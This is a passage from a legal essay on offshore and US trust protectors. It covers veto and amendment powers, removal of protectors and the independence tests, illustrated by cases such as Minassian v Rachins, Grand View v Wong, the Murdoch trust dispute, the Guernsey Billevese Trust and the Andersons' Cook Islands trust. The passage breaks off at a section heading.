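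Under the narrow role, Ines has to consent. If she knew that Calder had overlooked Clara's expensive illness, she could refuse until Calder took it into account. But if Calder then reasonably kept to its plan, she would have to sign, however unfair she found it.

Under the wider role, Ines can refuse because $800,000 is too little to leave for Clara. The portfolio then stays intact, and Daniel gets nothing for now. Under Birt's approach, she should not tell Calder that she will accept only $1.2 million. She can explain why she is worried about Clara, and Calder may propose $1 million. Ines should then consider whether that payment is acceptable, even if she would have preferred $700,000.

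The two roles lead to the same decision on most proposals. In either role, Ines can block an unlawful payment and will approve one that is lawful and sensible. She cannot use Daniel's rudeness to her as a reason to refuse. The choice of role matters only for payments that are lawful but, in her judgment, bad for the beneficiaries.

### What lawyers have made of the ruling

The ruling reverses which role drafters must spell out. In 2021 Kawaley required clear language to give a protector the wider role. Walkers' *Consent as control* (2026) now advises settlors who want only a watchdog to say so unequivocally in the trust. The decision binds courts in Bermuda, and courts in England and Jersey are likely to give it great weight. An American court would be free to read Helen's terms differently.

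Law firms describe the resulting discretion in slightly different ways. Macfarlanes, which acted for the losing A branch, treats fiduciary duties as the only limits on that discretion in *The role of the protector*. Carey Olsen's *A v C [2026] UKPC 11* describes the judgment as a practical middle road that keeps protectors from repeating the trustees' work. The Privy Council quoted Birt's limits at length without formally adopting each of them. A trustee whose protector insists on one exact figure would therefore probably have to argue that the protector is using the veto for an improper purpose.

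It is also unclear how much a court will do about a reasonable refusal. Mondaq's *In the representation of Summit Services* reports that a Jersey court examined a protector's refusal and blessed the trustee's decision. A blessing confirms that the trustee has acted properly, but it does not supply the missing consent. Stewarts describes a trustee who asked a court to direct the protector to consent or to break the deadlock itself. The court declined, on the principle that judges should not take over decisions a settlor has given to someone else. The protector's advocate had promised to consider carefully any comments the court made. Both accounts treat the Jersey and Bermuda rulings as still in conflict, but the Privy Council has now chosen the wider role, so a trustee has even less reason to expect a blessing to overcome a veto.

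Tax is another concern. If a tax authority treated a protector with wide discretion as a trustee, an offshore trust might become taxable where the protector lives. In the X Trusts case, the Supreme Court of Bermuda heard expert evidence on whether the wider role would have caused materially greater worry about British tax in the mid-1990s, but found it inconclusive. Kawaley also quoted a 1994 textbook's view that a protector was highly unlikely to count as a trustee, because a protector does not own the property and can only veto proposals. That reasoning would still apply after the 2026 ruling, since the wider role gives protectors no power to start a transaction. Specialists have nevertheless returned to the subject, as in Trusts and Estates' *The Tax Consequences of Protectors with the "Wider Role"* (2026).

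### How a veto differs from a power to direct

The two arrangements catch different mistakes because, even with the wider role, Ines can only respond to Calder's proposals, while Tom can order a sale of the boatyard shares even if Calder has never considered one.

A veto stops harmful acts because a bad payment goes through only if Calder proposes it and Ines approves it, but it also means that either of them can prevent a good one. Suppose Calder makes a hundred proposals, ten of them bad. If Ines refuses eight of the bad ones and nine of the ninety good ones, two bad payments go through and nine good ones fail. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A lost fortune is hard to recover, whereas Calder can usually propose a good payment again.

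A veto does little about omissions. If Calder leaves cash idle or never considers Clara's school fees, Ines has nothing to refuse. The drafters of the X Trusts tried to close part of this gap with a clause that forbids the trustees to vote the OpCo shares without consent and, read literally, also forbids them to abstain without it. But if the protectors object to how the trustees want to vote, the trustees may be left with no permitted option, because they also need consent to vote differently or abstain.

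A power to direct can correct an omission, because Tom can tell Calder to act. It is also less likely than a veto to produce deadlock, since Calder must normally comply. But if Tom orders a foolish sale, Calder's own judgment may not prevent it. Helen would get more protection against waste by giving Ines a veto, and more against neglect by giving someone a power to direct.

Delaware divides responsibility for losses in the same way, in section 3313 of title 12 of its code. A trustee that follows an adviser's direction is liable for the resulting loss only if it commits willful misconduct. Under subsection (c), a trustee that needs an adviser's consent, and asks for it but does not get it, is liable for the resulting loss only if it commits willful misconduct or gross negligence. The second standard is stricter, which fits the greater responsibility that a veto leaves with the trustee.

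Suppose Calder asks Ines to approve a payment for urgent repairs to Daniel's house. She refuses, and the roof collapses. Subsection (c) would protect Calder if it had asked in good time and explained the danger. The subsection might not protect Calder if it had sent a one-line request after the builder's offer had expired, since a court could find that grossly negligent. Daniel could try to sue Ines, but Helen's terms might protect her. In the 18 newer X Trusts, for example, protectors are liable only for "wilful fraud or wrongdoing".

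The subsection protects the trustee only when consent is missing. If Ines approves a reckless payment, Calder is still responsible for proposing it. If Calder never asks because it expects her to refuse, it cannot blame her for the loss.

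## Changing the terms of a trust: Minassian v. Rachins in Florida

A power to amend a trust, unlike a veto, can change who receives the property and perhaps who may sue over it. In *Minassian v. Rachins*, a Florida appeals court upheld an amendment that a protector made while two beneficiaries were suing the trustee.

### The widow's choice of protector

Zaven Minassian set up a trust in 1999 and rewrote it in 2008, with himself and his wife, Paula, as trustees. He died in 2010. The terms let Paula pay herself income and capital for her health, education and maintenance, and put those needs ahead of preserving the capital. Zaven's children, Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian, would share whatever was left when she died. They sued Paula for mismanaging the trust and demanded an accounting and repayment.

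Paula answered that the children had no right to sue because they were not beneficiaries of her trust, the Family Trust (Warner, 2014, *Paula Minassian v, Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian*). She argued that it would end at her death and that the children would then benefit from new trusts. The children replied that they would receive shares of the same trust. The trial judge found the wording unclear and let the suit continue.

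Paula then used a clause that let her appoint a protector after Zaven's death, and she appointed the man who had drafted the trust. He could amend the terms to correct ambiguities that a court might otherwise have to resolve, or drafting errors that defeated Zaven's intent. Any amendment had to either benefit the beneficiaries as a group, even if some of them were worse off, or further Zaven's probable wishes. The clause made his decisions "binding and conclusive on all persons". He rewrote the article on the children's shares so that the remaining property would pass into a new trust at Paula's death, as she had argued all along.

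The trial judge struck down the amendment. He now considered the document clear and read it as creating one trust that continued for the children. On that reading, the amendment contradicted Zaven's wishes. It also did not benefit the beneficiaries as a group, because Paula would no longer have to account to the children every year.

### How the appeals court read the trust

The children argued on appeal that a protector could not amend a Florida trust at all, relying on the older rule that trustees may not delegate their discretionary powers. Warner replied that Zaven, not the trustee, had granted this power, and that section 736.0808(3) of the state's trust code overrode the older rule anyway. Under that section, a trust's terms may give a trustee "or other person" the power to direct changes to the trust. The children also claimed that the code's procedures for modifying a trust were the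 only ones available, but that would have left the section without effect.

The harder question was whether the trust was ambiguous. Courts normally consider outside evidence of a settlor's intent only if the document is unclear, and a disagreement between the parties does not make it unclear. But one article ended the Family Trust at Paula's death, and in the next the settlor disclaimed any wish for a common trust. A third gave each child a "trust share", which could mean part of an existing trust or a new trust. Warner concluded that the terms were ambiguous.

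That conclusion brought the amendment within the protector's power to correct ambiguities and let the court consider his account of what Zaven had wanted. The protector had discussed the trust with Zaven twice, once in person and once by phone. He testified that the couple's lives had revolved around horse racing and legal gambling, and that Zaven wanted Paula to be able to live as before. Zaven had expected the children to sue, and apparently chose separate trusts to stop them from challenging her spending. Nobody contradicted this evidence. In December 2014 the three judges upheld the amendment, reasoning that Zaven had preferred to have a protector, rather than a court, resolve such problems.

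### Why the timing matters

Probate Stars, a law-firm blog, says the result allowed a protector to undo a trial court's adverse ruling in the middle of a lawsuit. Paula, the defendant, appointed the protector only after her defense had failed, and he then rewrote the clause on which that defense depended. He had written the unclear wording himself, so he had a reason to prefer a reading under which his draft had worked as planned. More was at stake than the size of the children's shares, because beneficiaries who cannot sue cannot enforce any of the trustee's duties.

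The decision has a reasonable defense. Ambiguities often emerge only when people argue over them, so a protector who had to stop work once a lawsuit began would be of limited use. The judges also found the ambiguity in the text themselves rather than taking the protector's word for it. If he had rewritten a clear clause, the amendment would have exceeded his power. But Warner mentioned the timing without considering whether it cast doubt on the protector's motives, and the main evidence of Zaven's intent came from him, though his own amendment was in dispute.

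The amendment helped Paula less than she had hoped. The children's case returned to the appeals court in 2018. Nakamura notes in *Rachins v. Minassian* that the terms still let Paula pay herself at her sole discretion. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the court held that the amendment was valid but that the children remained beneficiaries under Florida's trust code. They could still challenge improper or arbitrary payments. Paula was therefore accountable for how much money was left, even though the protector could decide which trust would receive it.

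### Wide words and a narrower purpose

An amendment can fall within the wording of a power and still be invalid. In the leading recent example, *Grand View v Wong*, a trustee used its power to add and remove beneficiaries, and no protector took part in the decision.

The brothers YC and YT Wang built the Formosa Plastics Group, one of Taiwan's largest conglomerates. On 10 May 2001 they arranged two trusts in Bermuda. The Global Resource Trust held company shares worth about $90 million for their descendants. The Wang Family Trust, despite its name, was a purpose trust, which pursues stated aims instead of benefiting particular people. It held about $567 million of shares to support the company and charitable work.

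The terms of the Global Resource Trust let its trustee add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons". In September 2005 the trustee added the Wang Family Trust's trustee as a beneficiary, excluded every member of the family and transferred the whole fund to the new beneficiary. The brothers had decided to keep their large personal shareholdings, which their children would inherit, and no longer saw a need for a separate family trust. Four of the trustee's five directors were the brothers' own children. Winston Wong, YC Wang's eldest son, sued in 2018. The fund had grown to about $560 million by the time the Bermuda Court of Appeal heard the case.

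In *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong*, the Privy Council (Richards, 2022) separated the scope of the trustee's power from its purpose. The trustee won on scope because the deed defined "person" to include anyone acting in a fiduciary capacity, but it lost under the proper purpose rule. Under that rule, a court first determines what the holder of the power was trying to achieve, then decides from the deed and the circumstances in which it was made whether the settlor gave the power for that end. A holder can break the rule while acting honestly, although lawyers used to call a breach "fraud on a power".

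The deed's terms indicated a family trust. They named only the brothers' descendants as possible recipients and gave them anything left after a hundred years. On the same day, the brothers had put a much larger fund into a trust that gave their families nothing. Richards concluded that the trustee could add and exclude people only to further the interests of one or more existing beneficiaries. For example, it could add a descendant's spouse or stepchild, or a charity to which a descendant owed a moral obligation. It could not remove the whole family in favor of a trust that could never benefit them. The Privy Council ruled against the transfer in December 2022, and the parties agreed that the trustee's decision was therefore void.

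The trustee had followed the Wang brothers' wishes, but those wishes had changed four years after they made the trust. In *Minassian*, the Florida protector relied on what Zaven had wanted when he made his. Trustees may consider a settlor's later wishes when they choose between proper uses of a power, but those wishes do not change the power's purpose. Otherwise the family's rights would have depended on the brothers' views from year to year.

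Richards rejected the stricter rule that Winston Wong's lawyers wanted, under which nobody could ever use such a power to destroy the basic character, or "substratum", of a trust. A settlor can grant a power to make fundamental changes, and a court has to read each deed to see whether the settlor did. Courts still strongly presume that a power to amend does not extend to changing the trust's purpose. Helen could rebut that presumption with express wording if she wanted Ines to be able to turn the family's trust into a charity.

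### Good faith and the Murdoch trust

The Privy Council decided *Grand View* without needing to doubt the directors' honesty, but in the Murdoch family's dispute the holder of the power had to prove that he had acted honestly.

Rupert Murdoch's irrevocable trust in Nevada would have passed joint control of his media companies to his four eldest children, Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James. He wanted Lachlan to have sole voting control and the other three to keep their financial interests. Fortune (2024), citing *The New York Times*, reported that the probate commissioner, Edmund Gorman, would allow the change if Murdoch could show that he was acting in good faith and for the sole benefit of his heirs. The power to change the trust was therefore Murdoch's own, though three directors of the trustee company, Cruden Financial Services, also approved its use.

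Murdoch argued that the whole family would be better off financially with Lachlan in charge. Gorman rejected the amendment in December 2024, after several days of evidence. He called the plan a "carefully crafted charade" to make Lachlan's executive roles permanent (Griffith, 2024, *Rupert Murdoch’s bid to ensure son Lachlan controls media empire is rejected*).

*Hemliga handlingarna avslöjar spelet bakom Murdochs tronskifte* (Colliander, 2026) reports what Gorman relied on. Murdoch had presented James as a troublemaker who should lose his say in the trust. As evidence, he cited a memo that Elisabeth's representative wrote after watching the television series *Succession*, but Gorman read it as a suggestion to appoint a mediator. Lachlan had told his father, without proof, that James was a source for a book about the family, but it was Lachlan's adviser who had given the book's author more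 than 14 hours of interviews, with Lachlan's approval. Gorman also found that the three directors had abused their discretion and breached their duty of loyalty. Their approval did not work as a safeguard because they had not used it to protect all the beneficiaries.

The result also depended on who had the burden of proof. In *McLean*, Linda needed evidence of Ponder's bad faith to overcome the clause that protected him, whereas Murdoch had to prove his own good faith, so any doubt about his motives counted against him. The amendment might have survived if his children had carried the burden and had no access to the memo or the family's messages.

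Gorman's decision was a recommendation that a district judge still had to accept or reject. The family settled in September 2025 without a judgment, so the case has little authority as precedent. According to Colliander, James, Elisabeth and Prudence each received about $1.1 billion and left the trust. New trusts benefit Lachlan and his younger sisters, Grace and Chloe, through a company that holds about 36.2% of Fox's Class B shares and 33.1% of News Corp's, according to Fortune (2025). Lachlan got the control his father had wanted for him, but the three who left negotiated a price for votes that the amendment would have taken without payment.

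For a while, other trustees could not learn anything from the case, because the district court had sealed the file in January 2024 and concealed that the case existed. The Nevada Supreme Court later ruled in *The New York Times Company v. The Second Judicial District Court* (FindLaw) that this blanket secrecy was an error. Gorman's 96-page recommendation became public in August 2026.

### Who may complain

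Even an improper amendment will stand if nobody with a right to challenge it does so. In 2012 Suzanne Ron created a trust in Texas for her three children, with her husband, Avi, as trustee and Gary Stein as protector. Stein could add beneficiaries from among the descendants of Avi's parents and those descendants' spouses, except Suzanne. Avi himself was therefore eligible, and Stein added him.

The couple's divorce became final in 2017. Two years later, Suzanne sued both men in federal court, alleging that Avi had moved about $1.3 million of the couple's shared property into the trust and that Stein had helped by making Avi a beneficiary. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing her claims against Stein, as JD Supra reports, and the district court agreed.

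In *Suzanne S. Ron versus Avishai Ron* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the dismissal. The trust's terms gave Stein his powers in a fiduciary capacity, and he was supposed to help achieve Suzanne's objectives. But Suzanne was not a beneficiary, and the judges found that Stein owed duties at most to the trust and its trustee. Her conspiracy claims also failed, partly because Stein had received none of the property. She lost because Stein owed her no duty, not because she lacked standing, but either way she could not get a ruling on whether he had used his power properly.

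Zaven's children were in a better position because they were due to receive what was left in the trust, so they could go on challenging Paula after the protector's amendment. Suzanne's children might also have been able to challenge Stein, since a new beneficiary could reduce what they received. But the Fifth Circuit's description of Stein's duties makes even their claim harder. If a protector owes duties only to the trust and the trustee, the person best placed to sue Stein over the decision was Avi, who had gained from it. The opinion is unpublished and sets no general precedent, so another court could read a similar clause more generously.

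### Testing an amendment in four steps

Taken together, the cases suggest four questions to ask about a disputed amendment:

1. **Scope:** Do the trust's words allow this change?
2. **Purpose:** Did the settlor give the power for this kind of end?
3. **Good faith:** Was the holder honestly pursuing that end?
4. **Standing:** Does the person complaining have a right to enforce the holder's duties?

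No court has adopted these steps as a single test, and the cases come from different legal systems, but the steps can still help organize a dispute.

Suppose Clara is twenty-eight, and Ines postpones the division of Helen's trust from Clara's thirtieth birthday to her fortieth. Ines explains that boatyards are selling badly and dividing the trust now would force the family to sell theirs cheaply. Ines's nephew works for Calder. If Calder charges 1% a year on the $2.4 million portfolio, it will earn about $240,000 in extra fees from the delay.

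The amendment passes the first step because Helen set no limits on Ines's power to amend. If Helen had used Zaven's clause, the amendment would fail this step, because a thirtieth birthday is not ambiguous.

Whether the amendment serves Helen's purpose is harder to decide. She wanted Ines to be able to adapt the trust to events Helen could not foresee, which would include avoiding a forced sale of the boatyard but not earning fees for Calder. The stated reason also covers only part of the amendment. Calder could divide the portfolio of ordinary shares and bonds on time without touching the boatyard, so Ines needs a separate reason for holding the portfolio back.

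A court would then look at Ines's motives. Her case would be stronger if she had ordered a valuation of the boatyard and talked to Clara before deciding, and weaker if the nephew had suggested the delay and she had looked for a justification afterwards. If Ines sincerely believed that Clara was too inexperienced to manage the money, she would have acted in good faith, but a court could still decide that Helen had not given her the power for that purpose.

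Clara has the clearest right to complain, because she would wait ten more years for her capital. Daniel could object for the same reason. If Helen were still alive, she would probably be in Suzanne's position. Helen could prevent an argument over standing by stating in the terms that Ines owes her duties to the beneficiaries and that each of them may enforce those duties.

Clara's lawyers should start with the arguments about scope and purpose, which a court can often decide from documents. Winston Wong won his argument about purpose without a trial, based on facts that the trustee itself had put forward. A dispute about good faith, like the Murdochs', usually requires witnesses and private messages, and Clara might spend a large part of her share obtaining them.

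## Independence of those who can remove trustees: a Guernsey case of 2025

Even if a court struck down Ines's amendment, she would remain the protector and could still dismiss Calder, so Clara might also want the court to remove Ines. On 8 August 2025 the Royal Court of Guernsey removed two protectors of a trust worth about $325 million. They had resisted the trustee's plan to replace the investment managers, and one of the protectors had a financial interest in those managers.

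### The Billevese Trust

Cynthia Bernheim's grandmother created the Billevese Trust and was its first beneficiary. After her grandmother died in 2021, Bernheim, who had no children, was the only beneficiary. The trust's terms set up a board of protectors in two classes. Bernheim could appoint and dismiss the Class B protectors, but she had no power over Class A, whose members were former business associates of her grandfather.

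According to Mills & Reeve's *Protector, interrupted* (2026), every protector had an equal vote and the board's decisions had to be unanimous, so either class could block the other. Families often use classes like these to balance relatives against professionals, or one generation against another. Class B owed their posts to Bernheim, so protectors she could not dismiss might have been a real safeguard if she had wanted to use the money unwisely.

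But the Class A protectors had ties of their own. Collas Crill's *Trusts* (2026) recounts that they also sat on the trust's investment committee and resolved to take a fee of 0.1% of the fund, about $325,000 on the 2023 figures. Bernheim's grandmother approved the fee in a letter she signed a few months before her death. The protectors were also protectors of other trusts, for relatives from whom Bernheim was estranged.

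After the grandmother died, the trustee reviewed the investments, partly because Bernheim's tax position was very different. A financial planner recommended new investment managers, and the trustee expected to save on running costs. Bernheim and the Class B protectors agreed. The Class A protectors refused to attend a board meeting unless the trustee first guaranteed that the existing managers would keep some of the assets. They also insisted on dealing with the trustee through an intermediary who had a role in the managers' business.

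Mondaq reports that when Bernheim asked them to step down, they replied that they did not have to "simply do what they are told". That is right in general, since a protector who always obeys the beneficiary cannot act as a check. They also argued that the court first had to decide whether protectors have the wider role, but the judge, Deputy Bailiff Roland, saw no need to. The wider role would probably not have helped them, because it lets a protector refuse a proposal that is bad for the beneficiary, and they were demanding business for the managers before they would discuss it.

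Roland found that the protectors' relations with Bernheim had broken down beyond repair and that this was harming the trust, which was enough to justify removing them. Their unmanaged conflict of interest strengthened the case for removal. Collas Crill, which represented Bernheim, calls the protectors' behavior misconduct, but in the passages it quotes, Roland found only a "good arguable case" on several of the accusations. That was enough to remove the protectors, but it would not be enough if Bernheim sued them for a loss.

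The court replaced the protectors with an experienced professional. Some months before the trial, they had offered to resign, but only if they could choose their successor. The two sides later agreed that the protectors would pay Bernheim's legal costs and give up their usual right to recover their own costs from the trust.

### Removal without proof of wrongdoing

Roland applied the test from *Letterstedt v Broers*, an 1884 Privy Council decision about trustees. Lord Blackburn reasoned that a court's main duty is to make sure that trustees carry out the trust properly. It may therefore remove a trustee whose staying would prevent this, even if the accusations are unproven or exaggerated. He said the main guide must be the beneficiaries' welfare and declined to lay down a more definite rule. He also noted that such disputes seldom reached the law reports, because trustees resigned on their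 own lawyers' advice.

A Jersey court applied this test to a protector in 2012, and Guernsey followed in 2015 in the K Trust case. As Appleby's *Royal Court of Guernsey adopts Jersey's approach for removal of a protector* explains, 11 of the 14 adult beneficiaries wanted the protector removed. She had fallen out with the settlor's wife, and the trustees could do little without her consent. Under the trust's terms, the protector herself held the power to remove the protector. The judge rejected a stricter rule from the Isle of Man, under which a court would remove a protector only if the trust would otherwise fail. The judge held that courts should not remove protectors lightly, but found sufficient grounds in this case because the breakdown in relations had held up the trust's affairs.

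Bermuda's chief justice adopted the same test in *In the Matter of a Trust Established by a Declaration of Trust* (Hargun, 2021), which concerned two family trusts known as FA and FB. The protector was a New York lawyer. Campaigners had secretly recorded him explaining how a West African minister could hide the source of questionable money, and a New York court publicly censured him in January 2019. He had promised to tell the trustee promptly about any official inquiry into his conduct, but did not mention this one until the trustee raised it.

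On 26 February 2019 the trustee telephoned to say that it would ask him to resign. He cut the call short and said he would dismiss the trustee instead. The next day he confirmed by email that he would do so "with all deliberate speed". The court suspended his power two weeks after the call. Hargun found that the beneficiaries' interests had not been his main concern, and that the trustee could justifiably refuse to work with him.

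His wife was next in line. Nobody accused her of misconduct, but she was also his law partner and he had chosen her, so Hargun passed her over. The new protector of the FA Trust was a lawyer who had long advised the beneficiaries' family. He was independent of the old protector, but hardly of the beneficiaries. This may be harmless where the beneficiaries all agree, as they did here. But in Helen's trust, a lawyer who had always acted for Daniel would be a poor choice to protect Clara.

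If a test does not require misconduct, a beneficiary who dislikes a protector's decisions could start a quarrel and then cite it as grounds for removal. Walkers' *Out with the old and in with the new* (2025) acknowledges that hostility can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Courts have long held that friction justifies removal only if it threatens the running of the trust. But in 2022 a Jersey court suggested giving more weight to a beneficiary's loss of confidence when the trust is discretionary, and less to who caused it. It reasoned that such beneficiaries have few enforceable rights and depend heavily on fair treatment.

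Suppose Ines refuses a large payment to Daniel, and he stops speaking to her. If she keeps answering Calder's letters and considering its proposals, Daniel should lose an application to remove her. Clara has a better case over the delayed division of the capital. She would have to show that keeping Ines in office was likely to damage the trust, for instance because Ines would not consider replacing Calder, which employs her nephew. Clara would not have to prove that Ines postponed the division to help him.

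### Why the appointments failed in Jersey

Roland thought the Class A protectors' insistence on choosing their successor made further litigation likely. A 2015 Jersey case, *Jasmine Trustees v L*, shows how a court judges such a choice. It concerned Piedmont and Riviera, the two family trusts that Birt ruled on six years later.

The father of the family was the protector of both trusts. He was fighting his daughter in the American courts over companies he controlled, and his two sons sided with him. In January 2014 he dismissed the trustees and appointed Kairos, a small New Zealand trust company. The old trustees asked Kairos about its suitability, and when its answers left serious gaps, they went to court instead of handing over the assets. That summer the father retired as protector and his sons replaced him. He appointed them for the Riviera Trust. Under the terms of the Piedmont Trust,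 a majority of the adult beneficiaries chose the protectors, and everyone but the daughter voted for the sons.

All of these steps followed the procedure in the trusts' terms. But Speck (2015), in *The P Trust and the R Trust*, distinguishes this formal validity from essential validity, which depends on how the holder of the power made the decision. The court held that a person choosing or removing a trustee or protector has four duties:

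- to use the power in good faith, for the benefit of all the beneficiaries together;
- to make a choice that a reasonable person with that power could make;
- to consider the relevant matters, and only those;
- to have no ulterior purpose.

The majority that chose the Piedmont protectors owed the same duties, even though they were beneficiaries themselves.

The appointment of Kairos failed because the father had not considered its expertise, experience or finances. He had worried instead about whether Jersey was on Italy's "white list" of approved jurisdictions, according to XXIV Old Buildings' *Royal Court of Jersey sets aside trustee and protector appointments*. The court treated dismissing the old trustees and appointing the new one as a single decision, so the old trustees were still in office.

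The sons were harder to reject because they were experienced professionals who knew the family, and the trusts' terms allowed a beneficiary to be protector. The court stressed that it could not intervene just because it would have chosen someone else. Williams, whose firm acted for the old trustees, reports that a choice has to be "outside the band within which a reasonable disagreement is possible" before the court can intervene. The court found that this choice met that test. The sons were in litigation with their sister, who would have challenged every decision they made. They also had a history of doing exactly what their father wanted and had paid little attention to their duties as company directors.

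Collas Crill's *Duties for the exercise of a fiduciary power….the smell test!* (2016) points out a puzzle in the judgment. The court said that if the appointments had been valid, it would not have removed the sons, because they had done nothing as protectors to cast doubt on their fitness. Yet it had predicted that they would seriously harm the administration of the trusts, which is the ground for removal under *Letterstedt*. Perhaps it wanted to see harm before removing someone validly appointed. If so, Clara should object to an unsuitable successor to Ines immediately rather than wait to see how the person behaves.

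A protector can make a surprising choice if they consider the right things. *Protector's decision to onshore trusts to pay more taxes* (Edwards and Nel, 2025) describes another Guernsey case, in which a protector replaced the local trustees with British ones so that the trusts would become liable to British tax. The adult beneficiaries lived in England and felt morally obliged to pay their share. The court approved the decision. Bedell Cristin concludes that a benefit need not be financial, but that a protector must still exercise independent judgment rather than just carry out a request.

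### The American tax test

American tax lawyers use a much more mechanical test of independence. Federal estate tax can apply to property that someone gave away years before death, if the giver kept the right to decide who would enjoy it. A settlor who can give the trustee orders has kept that right. It is harder to say whether a settlor who can only dismiss the trustee has kept it too.

In 1979 a Mrs. Wall created three trusts for her daughter and two granddaughters. The trustee, a Wisconsin trust company, could pay out money at its discretion. Mrs. Wall could replace it with another independent trust company, but she never did. After she died in 1987, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded $44,948 in additional tax, arguing that her power to replace the trustee amounted to holding the trustee's own powers. The IRS relied on *Corning*, a 1955 decision in which the court thought that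 a trustee whom the settlor could dismiss without cause "would probably accede to the grantor's wishes".

Nims (1993), in *Estate of Wall v. Commissioner*, found little support for the IRS's position. The estate tax precedents the IRS relied on concerned settlors who could appoint themselves. The Supreme Court had also defined a retained "right" as a power its holder could legally enforce, and Mrs. Wall could not have forced the trust company to pay anyone. Her estate won, and the IRS gave up the argument in *Revenue Ruling 95-58* (1995). A settlor may now keep an unrestricted power to replace the trustee, provided the new trustee is not "related or subordinate" to the settlor.

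The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 672* (2019) defines that phrase in subsection (c) with a closed list. It covers a spouse who lives with the settlor, and the settlor's parents, descendants, brothers, sisters and employees. It also covers companies in which the settlor and the trust have significant voting power, those companies' employees, and the settlor's subordinates at a company where the settlor is an executive. The list excludes anyone whose substantial interest in the trust could be harmed by the power, even a close relative.

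Suppose Helen is still alive and has kept the power to replace Calder for herself. The list sorts her candidates in an odd way:

| Possible new trustee | On the list? | Tie to Helen |
|---|---|---|
| A sister who has not spoken to her for ten years | Yes | Almost none |
| An outside lawyer who earns 60% of his fees from her | No | Could lose most of his income |
| A cousin who lives rent-free in a house she owns | No | Could lose her home |
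| Her unmarried partner of fifteen years | No | Shares her daily life |
| Daniel's wife | No | Her family hopes to inherit from Helen |

For some income tax purposes, the code presumes that people on the list do what the settlor wants unless the evidence shows otherwise. People who are not on the list are not necessarily independent. The list's advantage is certainty. Helen can check a name against it on the day she makes the appointment, whereas Bernheim needed a lawsuit to find out what a court thought of her protectors. But the list is relevant only to whether a settlor has really given the property away. Soled and Gans, in *Related Parties*, still think Congress should be as suspicious of related parties in estate and gift tax as it is in income tax.

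The list has a bigger gap as a general test of independence, because it covers only ties to the settlor. A stake in the trust's investment manager would not put anyone on the list, so it would have missed the conflict in the Billevese Trust. A family trust company described in an IRS letter partly addresses this by requiring at least one director who is neither a beneficiary nor related or subordinate to one. Friends and business partners could still qualify.

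### Dismissal without a reason

The guess in *Corning* about how trustees behave may have been right, even though it was a poor basis for a tax. Huber, writing for a trust company, calls it naive to think that a trustee will ignore a protector who can dismiss it at any time, even though the trustee owes its duties to the beneficiaries. He expects such a trustee to send the protector extra reports and perhaps to ask about every payment, even when the trust's terms do not require this work, which the trust pays for.

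A Michigan judge, by contrast, needs grounds to remove a trustee, such as a serious breach of trust, unfitness, persistent failure to run the trust effectively, or a substantial change of circumstances. Co-trustees can also be removed if their failure to cooperate substantially impairs the trust. A protector with power to remove "with or without cause" does not have to explain the decision.

Suppose Calder earns $24,000 a year from the trust, and Ines says she would like Daniel to have $150,000 for a new business. Her consent is needed only for payments above $200,000, so she has no formal say. Calder thinks $50,000 would be wiser, but either amount is reasonable, and no court would hold Calder liable for paying the larger one. If it refuses, Ines may dismiss it, and it would lose its yearly fee. It pays the $150,000, and Ines has in effect gained a power to direct payments that Helen never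 gave her. If she had asked for $2 million, Calder would have had more reason to resist, because it might have had to repay the money itself. Fear of dismissal therefore distorts a trustee's judgment most when several decisions are lawful, and a court is unlikely to correct the result.

The same fear makes Calder invest idle cash and answer letters, which is why Helen gave Ines the power. How strong the fear is depends on the trustee. Losing Helen's trust would matter less to a company with thousands of clients than to a lawyer with only a few.

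The Jersey and Bermuda courts held that even a power to dismiss without cause has limits if its holder is a fiduciary. Ines would breach her duty if she dismissed Calder for refusing to favor Daniel. But a protector who gives no reasons leaves little evidence of a breach. The New York lawyer announced his plan in a telephone call and an email, which gave the trustee time to reach a judge. A more careful protector would have sent a signed notice of removal without revealing the plan first. The trustees of the FA, FB, Piedmont and Riviera trusts all resisted a protector, but trustees who give in rarely appear in law reports, so we cannot tell from these cases how common resistance is.

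Helen could let Ines dismiss Calder for any honest reason, provided Ines gives sixty days' notice and states the reason in writing, with copies to Daniel and Clara's guardian. Ines could easily write that the cash had been idle for a year, but she would find it harder to write that Calder had refused to give Daniel $150,000. If she invented another reason, Clara's guardian would have two months to question it.

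## When protectors face court orders: the Andersons' Cook Islands trust

Unlike the protectors in the Guernsey case, who were at odds with the trust's only beneficiary, Denyse and Michael Anderson were the settlors, beneficiaries and protectors of their own trust. In 1998 an American judge ordered them to bring the trust's money back to the United States, where it might repay defrauded investors. They replied that they had no power to do so.

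### Pet tags and a trust in the Pacific

*FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out the facts. A company called Sterling sold novelties such as talking pet tags and water-filled dumbbells through late-night television commercials. Some time after April 1997, the Andersons' telemarketing company began selling investors shares of the proceeds, called "media units," for $5,000 each. A unit paid its owner $7.50 for each item that viewers bought during 201 commercials, up to five items per commercial. The telemarketers predicted the maximum payout, which would have turned $5,000 into about $7,500 within 90 days.

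Viewers bought too few pet tags, and Sterling apparently paid earlier investors with money from later ones. The Andersons' company took 45% of every investment as commission. It may have raised at least $13 million and kept an estimated $6.3 million.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued in April 1998. The Andersons did not deny that Sterling had run a Ponzi scheme, but said it had fooled them too. Before trial, the judge froze the defendants' assets and ordered them to bring back everything they owned or controlled abroad.

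The Andersons' commissions were in the Cook Islands, a small Pacific country whose courts do not enforce American orders of this kind. The couple had set up a trust there in July 1995 to protect their assets from business risks. Its three trustees were the Andersons themselves and AsiaCiti, a trust company licensed under Cook Islands law.

### How the duress clause worked

A duress clause requires a trustee or protector to ignore instructions given under compulsion. It can have an honest use. If Daniel threatened Ines until she signed her consent to his $900,000, the clause would let the Calder Trust Company disregard her signature.

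The Andersons' trust treated a court order as the same kind of threat. An "event of duress" included any order, from any court in the world, that in the protector's opinion might restrict the trustees' free use of the property. Any trustee living in the territory where such an event occurred automatically stopped being a trustee.

On May 12 the Andersons faxed AsiaCiti, asking it to account for the money and send it back. AsiaCiti called the judge's order an event of duress, removed the Andersons as trustees, and refused both requests.

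The judge found the Andersons in civil contempt, which allows a court to fine or jail people until they obey. He gave them almost two weeks to comply. They tried to appoint their children as trustees, but AsiaCiti removed the children too because the duress was continuing. On June 17 the judge sent the couple to jail. He released them in December, though he found them still in contempt.

### Why being protectors defeated their defense

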